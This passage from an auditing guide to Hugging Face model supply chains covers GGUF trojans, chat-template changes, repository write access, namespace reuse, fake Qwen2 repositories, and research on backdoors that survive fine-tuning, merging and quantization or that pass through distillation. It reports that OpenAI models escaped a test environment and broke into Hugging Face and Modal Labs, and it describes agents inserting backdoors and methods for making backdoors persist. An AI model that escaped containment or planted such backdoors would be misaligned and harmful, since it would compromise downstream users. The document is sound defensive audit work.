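If the original is too large to convert, the auditor can compare samples of the weights. modelDNA, which measures how similar two models' weights are, can do this for a GGUF file once it has decoded the rounded blocks and undone the row reordering from step 3. Bin Adil and Aamir tried it on a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1, reading 149 MB of the file. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

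A score of 0.998 identifies the parent, but someone could still have fine-tuned the model before quantizing it. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, a cosine of $c$ means that the difference is $\sqrt{1/c^2 - 1}$ times the size of the original weights, or about 6% for this copy. One fine-tuned model in their tests, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, scored 0.9998 against its parent, a difference of only 2%. Fine-tuning had changed that model less than rounding changed the Mistral copy, and modelDNA mislabelled it as a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir say that the program can't reliably separate the two cases at four bits or below. An auditor who suspects hidden fine-tuning should rebuild the copy or compare a higher-precision version.

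Neither method of comparing weights covers the chat template. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* page describes a program that runs a copy's template and the original's on the same ten conversations and compares the resulting text. This is better than comparing the templates' source code, because many edits to a template don't change the text the model receives.

The program's developer surveyed the 400 most downloaded GGUF repositories in September 2026, taking at most two per publisher. Only 185 could be compared with an original. Of these, 26 (14.1%) produced a different prompt from the original, or 26.8% when weighted by downloads. Most of the differences appeared when the conversation involved tools, such as a search function the model could call. Four copies differed only in those conversations, so testing them with an ordinary chat would have missed the difference. One of the four was Qwen's own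 GGUF release of a Qwen model, so official copies need the same check.

Faulty or altered templates are therefore much more common than malicious ones, at least among popular copies. Publishers edit templates to get around bugs in the loader, so some of the 26 may be improvements, and the auditor needs to know the reason for each difference.

The 215 repositories outside the comparison include 71 that name no base model and 59 that name a base model no longer on the hub. An auditor who relies on a converted or quantized copy should save the original while it is still available.

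Ten test conversations won't reveal a template that reacts to a rare phrase, so the auditor should also read the template and look for conditions that depend on the user's words and for text that resembles a command. The template in the file may not be the one that runs, because some loaders can replace it. Ollama, for example, compares each template with a list of 37 known ones and can substitute its own version if it finds a close match.

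The remaining check is for extra bytes. The file's header gives the position and size of every array, so the weights should end at

$$\text{start of data} + \max_i(\text{offset}_i + \text{size}_i).$$

Suppose the data starts at byte 6,000,000, and the last array starts 4,000,000,000 bytes after that and takes up 20,000,000 bytes. The weights then end at byte 4,026,000,000. If the file is 4,037,470,000 bytes long, the loader never reads the last 11.47 MB, which is the size of Mir2k's trojan. A few bytes of padding are normal.

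Looking only at the end of the file isn't enough, because Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after one copy of the trojan. Mir2k compressed the other copy, which removed the patterns that scanners recognize. Düzgün's program, gguf-radar, measures the extra bytes and can write a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick hasn't tested the program and recommends running it in isolation because it is only days old. Safetensors files don't need this check because their loader rejects any file that the declared arrays don't fill exactly.

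### When a faithful copy behaves differently

A copy can pass all of these checks and still behave differently from the original, because rounding changes every calculation slightly. The effect is usually small. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) quantized five models of about 7 billion weights to eight and four bits. Mistral-7B changed least and LLaMA-3-8B became slightly worse at four bits, but Orca2-7B deteriorated significantly.

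The damage can also be limited to one file. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested 216 quantized builds of small models and labelled a build unusable if its accuracy fell to near zero on both tests. Other builds of the same model could be unaffected. A good result for an eight-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that a three-bit copy works, even one from the same publisher. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) is about quantized models in public registries that don't work at all.

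An attacker can also plan the change in advance. Many slightly different weights round to the same stored number. In the example above, 0.21 and 0.19 both become 2. The publisher of a model can therefore choose weights that behave well at full precision but harmfully once rounded. Someone who tests the original finds nothing wrong, and an honest volunteer who converts it correctly then creates the harmful version.

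*Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated this for GGUF. In one test, the attack aimed to make Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, insert a chosen keyword into its answers. The keyword appeared 0.2% of the time at full precision and 50.1% of the time after six-bit quantization. With an earlier attack, it appeared 0.1% of the time in both cases. GGUF chooses each block's scale from all the weights in the block, which defeated the earlier attack but not the new one.

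Rebuilding the file can't detect this attack, because the auditor's copy would match the volunteer's and behave just as badly. Trusting only careful converters doesn't help either, because the original's publisher is at fault. The auditor has to test the exact file the system runs, with the same loader and chat template, and compare its answers with the original's.

The number of tests determines what the auditor can rule out. A behaviour that appears in half of all answers will show up almost immediately. One that appears in 1% of answers has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 tests. Ordinary tests will probably never trigger a behaviour that depends on a phrase only the attacker knows.

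To check Quinn's copy, the auditor can run both versions on the same few hundred questions and compare which documents each one finds. They should build a separate document index for each version.

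## Counting the accounts that can change a model

`helpdesk` loads Quinn's copy without pinning a commit, so the file can change after it has passed every test. Anyone who can write to `quinn/search-gguf` can replace it, and the same is true of `ann/tone` and `lab/base`. Maintainer reach applies to these repositories much as it does to npm packages, but the accounts are harder to count. The npm registry lists each package's maintainers, while Hugging Face shows a repository's owner, which may be an organization with any number of members.

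### Owners, roles and tokens

The part of a model's name before the slash identifies its owner. `ann/tone` belongs to Ann's user account, so only she can change it. `lab/base` belongs to an organization, which groups user accounts and manages models, datasets and Spaces, according to Hugging Face's *Organizations*. Members use their own accounts, and their roles determine what they can change.

Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* names four roles. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* uses the same four for resource groups, a paid feature that divides an organization's repositories among teams:

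| Role | Can change existing models? | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| read | No | |
| contributor | Only in repositories they created | Create repositories |
| write | Yes, throughout the organization or group | Create, delete and rename repositories |
| admin | Yes, as for write | Add and remove members, and change their roles |

Every account on an npm package's maintainer list can publish the package. On the hub, however, a member of the lab may have only the read role, or may have write access to the lab's speech models and no access to `lab/base`. Organization admins can manage every resource group and move repositories between them. No member can therefore have more reach than the whole organization, and its admins have that full reach.

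An admin can increase the number of accounts with write access by turning on auto-join, which adds every current and future member of the organization to a resource group at a chosen role. If that role is write, each new member can change the group's models without anyone approving their access individually.

Users can also create access tokens for their scripts, as on npm. A token may be read-only, have all of its owner's write access, or cover only selected repositories. Tokens don't add to the count of writers, but thieves can find them in places such as build servers and public scripts. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported that exposed Hugging Face tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft.

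An outsider can see a public repository's owner, files and commit history, but not its tokens or its owner's resource groups. Many organizations show some members on their public page, but not their roles. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the read role lets a member see the members list, so an outside auditor shouldn't assume that the public list is complete.

### Lower and upper bounds

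The auditor can still put limits on the number of writers. Let $W(r)$ be the accounts that can write to repository $r$, $W^-(r)$ the accounts that the evidence shows can write to it, and $W^+(r)$ all those that might. If $L$ is the set of repositories that the system loads without pinning, then

$$\Big|\bigcup_{r \in L} W^-(r)\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\bigcup_{r \in L} W(r)\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\bigcup_{r \in L} W^+(r)\Big|.$$

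The commit history gives the lower bound:

1. List the accounts that committed to the main branch in the past year.
2. Remove those whose changes arrived only through pull requests, since somebody else accepted them. Hugging Face's conversion bot appears in many histories this way without having write access.
3. Remove names that don't match a current member. People leave, and the author's name on a Git commit is free text that anyone can fake.
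4. If no one remains, the lower bound is one, because somebody must administer the organization.

For the upper bound, the auditor counts every known member. If the member list is incomplete, the auditor should enter "unknown" rather than the company's headcount, which leaves out contractors and forgotten accounts.

Suppose the lab confirms that it has 40 members. The history of `lab/base` has seven names, but three came from pull requests and another belongs to someone who has left. The other three set the lower bound, so between 3 and 40 accounts can write to the model. Ann and Quinn add one account each, so between 5 and 42 hub accounts can change what `helpdesk` loads. If Ann is also one of the lab's 40 members, the upper bound falls to 41.

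The quickest way to narrow this range is to ask the lab how many accounts can write to that repository. A lab that won't name its staff may still share the count.

### A few accounts, many downloads

The second part of maintainer reach is everything that depends on an account's models. Nobody can compute this for a whole hub, because programs don't have to declare which models they load. Downloads are the usual substitute. Longpre and colleagues analysed Hugging Face's logs, counting at most one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

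That threshold removed about a million of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads. The 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since June 2020, about 0.15% of the hub, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. The number of models an account has uploaded is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its theft would do.

Downloads are also concentrated by account:

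| Rank | June 2020 to August 2025 | August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google, 6.5% | lmstudio-community, 16.4% |
| 2 | stable-diffusion, 5.4% | deepseek-ai, 9.6% |
| 3 | Bingsu, 5.3% | comfy, 5.4% |
| 4 | lllyasviel, 4.7% | Qwen, 4.6% |
| 5 | Facebook, 4.6% | stable-diffusion, 3.6% |
| Top ten together | 41.5% | 53.4% |

The npm and hub figures measure different things. The 20 npm accounts reached half of all packages, including packages that depend on them only through other packages. Ten accounts have over half of the hub's recent downloads, but that share counts only downloads of their own models, most of which have no live dependents on the hub apart from adapters.

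Three of the recent top ten accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, mainly repackage other people's models. Together they had 24.4% of recent downloads, and for those downloads the account that could have replaced the file was not the one that trained the model.

Longpre and colleagues also measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 if one account has every download and $1/n$ if $n$ accounts have equal shares. The ten recent shares alone make the index at least 0.046. The remaining accounts each have at most 2.2%, so they can add at most about 0.010. The index is therefore between 0.046 and 0.057, the same as if 18 to 22 accounts had split all the downloads equally.

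Concentration was much higher in 2021. The paper gives starting values of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these must be the wrong way round. Combining developers into countries cannot lower the index, because $(a+b)^2$ is never less than $a^2 + b^2$. Even a developer index of 0.3 would be about the same as if three accounts had equal shares. The index then fell for several years as volunteers began to share image models, and rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

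Downloads of a derivative model can be credited to its uploader or to the developer of its base model, and the choice matters to an auditor. The ranking of accounts appears to credit the uploader, which is suited to studying the risk from stolen accounts. The paper's charts of market share over time credit the base model's developer, which is suited to studying inherited faults. The finding that nine tenths of the models in one crawl trace back to 161 base models is also relevant to inherited faults rather than stolen accounts, since the owners of those base models can't alter the fine-tuned copies.

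The other choice is to count a download only if the model was less than a year old. Longpre and colleagues do this because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. For example, the test system of vLLM, a program for serving models, regularly downloads a small model called OPT-125M. The age limit is sensible for measuring popularity, but an auditor should count old models and automatic downloads, because a test server that loads a malicious file is infected even if nobody uses the model's answers.

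### Equal reach, different risks

Facebook and lllyasviel have almost the same share of all-time downloads, 4.6% and 4.7%. Bingsu has a larger share, almost all of it from two image-detection models. These accounts look about equally dangerous if we measure only reach, but Facebook is the account of Meta's researchers, while the other two each appear to be run by one person.

The organization has more accounts to steal than a lone volunteer. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, as in the earlier npm example, the risk to the volunteer's models is 1%. The number of accounts that can write to `lab/base` is uncertain, and the risk ranges from 3% with 3 writers to 33% with 40. A company can require stronger logins, but with 40 writers, each account would have to be about 40 times safer than the volunteer's to bring the risk down to 1%.

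A volunteer's account is riskier in other ways. A company is more likely to have someone on duty who notices a strange upload and can reverse it. A thief who locks out a volunteer has locked out the only person with write access, so only the hub can restore the files. Volunteers may also leave, which does less immediate harm than it would with an npm package because weights keep working without maintenance. But a volunteer who deletes the account also gives up its name.

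A reach figure should therefore come with the type of owner, the date of the last commit and the bounds on the number of writers.

### Names that somebody else can register

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a repository with the old model's name and upload something else. Programs that load the model by name alone will fetch the new files.

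If the owner deletes the account without transferring the model, the model disappears and programs that download it fail, which is a warning sign. A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose the lab merges with another company, moves `lab/base` to `biglab/base` and deletes its old organization. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so `helpdesk` keeps working and nobody has a reason to edit the code. If a stranger then registers `lab` and uploads a model called `base`, the redirect stops and `helpdesk` loads the stranger's model.

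Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose owners' accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection back to them. Both services deployed the model, which gave the researchers access to the machine running it. On Vertex AI, the model ran in a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

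Google had marked the model as verified for deployment, but that check was tied to the model's name, and the name's owner could change. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects, a problem that cloud providers' scans will not fix.

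An auditor can test each name in the inventory by requesting it from the hub:

- If the hub answers with code 404, the model is missing. The auditor should check whether the owner still exists and remove the name from the code.
- If it answers with code 307, it is redirecting to a new name. The code should use the new name, whether or not the old owner still exists.

The test has to cover names inside downloaded files as well as those in the operator's own code. `helpdesk` gets the name `lab/base` from the configuration of Ann's adapter, so it would still request the abandoned name even if its developers corrected every line they wrote.

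If no one owns a name, anyone who can open an account could claim it, so the upper bound on writers is everyone who can open an account. Pinning a commit helps because a stranger's repository under that name won't contain the old commit, so the download fails and no malicious file arrives.

### Lookalikes and the fake Qwen2 models

An attacker who can't get a company's real name can choose one that resembles it. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering organizations on Hugging Face whose names match or resemble those of known companies. In one test, a security researcher set up such an organization, and employees of the real company found it and joined. The researcher, an outsider, controlled the account and could have replaced anything they uploaded there. An auditor who saw real employees listed as members could easily have mistaken the organization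 for the company's own.

Popularity doesn't show that a name is genuine either. The repository described earlier that imitated an OpenAI release reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to daily.dev.

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories, which date from autumn 2026, posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. They targeted people who run models on graphics servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack, and the malicious code ran if those users had enabled the permissive `trust_remote_code` setting.

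The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the script because they scanned for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for harmful behaviour in Python code.

That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, almost nine tenths of the campaign's total of over 32,000. There is much less evidence of actual infections. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later.

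Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version could break out of a container and take over the host server. When Antipov's report came out, a copy of the main repository was still available under another account. A list of bad accounts therefore goes out of date almost immediately, and an account's past reach doesn't help because the attacker can open a new one. The auditor should instead find the developer's official account through the developer's website and compare its name letter by letter with the repository owner's.

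### The hub as an account

Whoever controls Hugging Face's servers can change what any repository delivers. For an audit, the hub therefore counts as an account that reaches all three of `helpdesk`'s model repositories and the more than three million others that Düzgün scanned. A greedy search for the most dangerous accounts would pick it first. Hugging Face also reaches `helpdesk` through the loader, `transformers`, which it publishes.

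Pinning protects less against the hub than against a repository's owner, because the hub supplies both the list of commits and the files. To detect a substitution by the hub, the operator needs file hashes that the operator recorded earlier and stored outside the hub.

The intrusion at Hugging Face that began with a malicious dataset, described earlier, lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. The company's first statement didn't identify the AI model behind the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment, and that they also got into another company, Modal Labs. The first statement from Hugging Face, dated 16 July, and its technical report of 27 July, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes, give these findings:

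| Part of the system | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|
| Internal datasets | The intruder opened five, which held solutions to security challenges |
| Credentials | The intruder took several, and Hugging Face replaced them |
| Source code | The intruder had write access, but a review found no unauthorized commits |
| Published packages and container images | They match their expected hashes |
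| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering |
| Customer and partner data | Still under review on 16 July; unaffected according to the later report |

The finding about packages is stronger than the one about models because Hugging Face builds its own packages and knows what their hashes should be. It has no equivalent list for models, which other people upload and can change at any time. An operator who recorded the hashes of its models before 9 July can compare them with the current hashes. noze points out that both findings come from Hugging Face, the victim, and that no outside investigator has confirmed them.

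The intruder also gained access in two ways that a count of visible accounts would miss, because neither would appear in any model's list of writers. Someone had mistakenly given a shared service account too much access, so one stolen credential gave the intruder administrator rights over several internal clusters. A compromised GitHub app gave the intruder write access to source code.

Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. An auditor can ask Ann, Quinn and the lab whether they did.

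Nvidia may soon own the hub. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about 12.93 billion dollars. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's hardware.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

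The sale would put the hub, a major loader and the drivers for Nvidia's graphics processors under one company, without adding a writer to any repository. An audit made today should list Hugging Face and Nvidia as separate owners, record the date, and combine their reach if the sale goes through.

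## Deciding which faults pass from a model to its derivatives

Stronger logins at the lab would help keep a thief from replacing `lab/base`, but they wouldn't remove a fault already in its weights or in models derived from it. An auditor who learns of such a fault needs to know which derivatives share it. Reach counts the paths a fault could take, but each fine-tune, merge or conversion along a path may remove it, so counting descendants doesn't show which ones have the fault.

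### Reach with probabilities

A weighted version of reach gives each arrow a probability $p$ that a fault in the parent is also in the child. If every model in the family has one parent, the chance that a descendant has the fault is the product of the probabilities on the path to it. Adding up those chances gives the expected number of affected derivatives:

$$E(b) = \sum_{d \in D(b)} \; \prod_{e \in P(b,d)} p_e,$$

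where $D(b)$ is the set of descendants of $b$, $P(b,d)$ is the path from $b$ to $d$, and $p_e$ is the probability for arrow $e$.

Suppose a base model has 100 children, each with 10 children of its own. If every arrow has the same $p$, the expected number is $100p + 1{,}000p^2$:

| $p$ | Children affected | Grandchildren affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 250 | 300 |
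| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The first row shows ordinary reach. Cutting $p$ to a tenth divides the total by 55 because most of the derivatives are two steps from the base.

The formula assumes that a fault's chance of surviving one step doesn't depend on whether it survived the previous one, which can be badly wrong. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 because half of all faults survive every step and the other half survive none. Any fault that survives the first fine-tune then also survives the second, and the expected total is 550 instead of 300. A merged model needs a different calculation because it has several parents. If two of them have the fault and each passes it on independently with probability 0.5, the merged model has it with probability 0.75.

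Researchers usually process one faulty model in one way and report how often the fault still shows. They rarely measure $p$ itself. If a trigger works on 20% of attempts after fine-tuning, the derivative still has the fault, and an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once 67% of the time. Before estimating $p$ from such a result, an auditor has to decide how often a fault must show to count as passed on.

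### Malicious code and unsafe formats

Malicious code in a pickle file seldom reaches a derivative. A developer who fine-tunes, merges or quantizes the model opens the file, which can run the code, and then saves the weights from memory into a new file. The code isn't part of the weights, so an ordinary save leaves it out. The main danger is to the developer's machine, where the code could tamper with whatever the developer makes next. Copying the file without opening it always passes the code on.

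Companion files are more likely to pass an attack to derivatives. A fine-tuned model with an unusual design needs the same Python files as its parent, so its uploader will normally copy them or point to the parent's repository. Fine-tuners often keep the parent's chat template too, and conversion to GGUF copies it into the new file. A malicious instruction in the code or the template can therefore reach a derivative whose weights are completely different.

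An unsafe format is a weaker fault, since it means only that the file could hold malicious code. Whoever saves a model chooses its format, but many people keep the one they started with. Nguyen and colleagues checked the 24 fine-tuned derivatives of `distilbert-student`, the sentiment classifier with the flagged pickle file. Four had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 (83%) still used pickle.

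### What flags on derivatives can show

That family was one example in a much larger survey by Nguyen and colleagues. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026, and found the names of 3,757 of them in code on GitHub. Some of those mentions are harmless. For example, the most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one Hugging Face made for software tests.

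Only 136 of the flagged models have a declared child. Together they have 419 children, of which 43 are also flagged. That is about 10%, but it doesn't estimate $p$ because an unscanned model can't have a flag, and most of the 24 `distilbert-student` derivatives had never been scanned. If scanners had covered only 100 of the 419 children, the same 43 flags would mean a rate of 43%.

Some of the 43 flags may also be for faults that the child's own developer introduced. The 419 children are far from independent. Four families supply 206 of them, including 100 from the object detector YOLO11, so the habits of a few groups of developers could change the figure substantially. A smaller problem is that the survey also reports 57 flagged models with a flagged parent, which should be the same models as the 43 flagged children, and does not explain the difference.

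Estimating $p$ would require scanning every child of a set of flagged models for its parent's particular fault. It would also require scanning the children of similar unflagged models to learn how often the fault appears without inheritance.

A flag means that a scanner found code that could run when the file opens, a suspicious structure in the network, or an unsafe operation that could run later. It doesn't prove that a program mentioning the model is in danger or that anyone meant harm, and many flags on pickle files are false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues examined how projects load 289 of the flagged models and found 553 places where the code lacked a relevant safeguard. Some of these only omit PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which is on by default from version 2.6, so their exposure depends on which version each project installs.

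The missing flags matter more here because a file scanner can't detect behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. A model without a flag may still have either of the two remaining kinds of fault.

### Backdoors after fine-tuning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Re-saving a model at the same precision leaves every weight unchanged, so the backdoor always survives. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which usually weakens a backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it.

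Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor. When the model met a code comment with the words "TEST MODE", it sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then played the part of an unsuspecting developer. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmless records of an agent fixing software, and followed this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This is how often the trigger worked in 100 tests:

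| Model size (weights) | Before | After fine-tuning | After both stages | After both, if built to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had no measurable effect on what remained. (With 100 tests, a one-point change is too small to distinguish from noise.) A second round of training therefore shouldn't be assigned the same $p$ as the first.

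For the last column, the attacker trained the model further before releasing it. The method relies on how fine-tuning works. Each step moves the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g_c$, where $g_c$ is the gradient of the error on the clean data and $\eta$ is the step size. If $L_b$ is the model's error at carrying out the backdoor and $g_b$ is its gradient, then, approximately,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c.$$

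When the two gradients point in similar directions, the last product is positive, and training on harmless data makes the backdoor stronger. An attacker doesn't need to see the developer's data to look for weights where this happens.

The backdoored 30-billion-parameter model also performed worse than its clean version, which a careful user might notice. It solved only 6.7% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while the clean version solved 33.7%. An auditor who suspects a base model can compare its scores with those its original developer published.

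Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied the same idea to the choice of trigger, using models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on clean data for the task the attacker had targeted, then on programming and mathematics mixed with some data from the targeted task. Their trigger still worked at least 99% of the time, while a plain trigger worked no more than 2% of the time on the two larger models. Without the targeted-task data in the second round, their trigger's success rate on the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%.

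Ordinary performance tests may not reveal faults that survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. After fine-tuning to classify news articles, the backdoored model still leaked its private instructions about 40% of the time when triggered, yet its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

Fine-tuning can produce a fault that the parent never showed. The models in *Watch your steps* (2025) behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them, and then put the word "McDonald" into up to half of their answers. This happened with three of the four datasets, while the fourth counteracted it. An auditor who tests only the parent would miss the fault, and so has to test the child as well.

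### Backdoors after merging and quantization

Merging a backdoored model with clean models tends to dilute the backdoor, because the clean models don't have the weight changes that produce it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with clean versions trained for two other tasks. An ordinary backdoor that had worked every time before merging stopped working completely with all four merging methods they used. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92% to 100% of the time.

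Their comparison with an older attack shows how abruptly the result can change. In that attack, the attacker multiplies the weight changes behind the backdoor before uploading the model. When the changes were multiplied by 2, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time after merging, and when they were multiplied by 3.5, it always worked. However, the stronger version was obviously flawed, because the model scored zero on its intended task before merging.

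Developers can also use dilution as a defence. *Lethe* (2025) merges a suspect model with a clean one, which brought a backdoor's success rate below 10% in most of its tests on Llama-2. But merging is a poor defence against an attacker who has planned for it. Chen, Chen and colleagues built such an attack in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026). Their model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but after someone merges it with clean relatives, the trigger makes the merged model comply, so testing each parent separately would miss the backdoor. The attacker puts the original weights close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so that merging pushes them across.

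Quantization is less likely than merging to disrupt an ordinary backdoor. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested image classifiers and found that their backdoors worked more than 99% of the time at eight bits and more than 90% at four. Tools for detecting the backdoors succeeded in two of ten trials at full precision and in none at eight bits, so an auditor should run such tools on the original model as well as on the quantized copy.

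*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports less regular results. AI agents inserted backdoors by editing the weights of models that handle both images and text. A backdoor that Claude Opus 5.5 put into one content-moderation model still worked every time after the model was quantized to four or eight bits. In the other moderation models, quantization removed the backdoor but also broke the model, although the unedited versions still worked when quantized. A backdoor in PaliGemma, which the researchers used to read text in images, worked 96% of the time at four bits and never at eight, so coarser quantization isn't a more reliable way to remove backdoors.

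Quantization can also activate a fault, as in the GGUF attack from *Mind the Gap*, where the harmful behaviour appears only after rounding. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), some combinations of model and rounding method resisted such attacks almost completely. Preparing the attack lowered the full-precision language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The experiments used models of about 1 billion weights, so they don't show what happens in larger ones.

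The person who quantizes a model can add a backdoor even if the original is clean. A weight halfway between two stored values can be rounded up or down, and an attacker can choose the combination of roundings that produces the backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports success rates of nearly 100% for this kind of attack, even at eight bits. No value of $p$ covers this case, because the parent has no fault to pass on. The auditor has to treat the person who made the quantized copy as a possible source of faults.

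### Traits that pass through generated data

`lab/base` learned from text that `lab/teacher` wrote. It took no weights from the teacher, but a student model can still pick up traits that the text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it write lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

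In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which it did 95.5% of the time. Students trained on about 90,000 of its number sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time, and never did so for men's names. In another test, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before that training.

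In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next piece of text, which contain much more information than the piece the teacher chose. With the chosen text alone, the French backdoor needed a dataset of 4.5 million sequences and reached 17% at best.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary instructions refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, hardly more than the 0.75% before training. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same kind of instructions refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. These figures are for the most successful of four triggers, which consisted of common words such as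 "name" and "many", so a rarer trigger might not transfer as well.

Knowledge of test questions passed more easily. When a teacher had trained on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the smallest student trained on its number sequences scored 8.9 percentage points higher on that test than one taught by a clean teacher. The corresponding gap on GPQA, a harder test, was 1.5 points. That is about three of its 198 questions, too few to prove much.

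In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher assigns probabilities to it. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that this method reliably passes on a backdoor if a small share of the training inputs contain the trigger. On one task, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in every type of student.

Traits pass from teacher to student much more readily when the two share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model biased toward cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the one built on Llama did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models, and Dubiński and colleagues found none when they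 tried to pass a letter-counting skill to a student with a different base model.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weak transfer between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students beat all the controls, with a median increase of 2.5 points. A small, erratic effect would explain why they found some transfer after searching thousands of runs for it, while the studies that tried a few settings found none.

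Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from training with adapters. In their tests it was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. In Nief and Fu's tests, the effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them. An auditor could therefore miss a trait by testing with the wrong instructions.

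Reading the training data does not protect against inherited faults. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase other people's sentences. Training student models on the paraphrases raised their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it.

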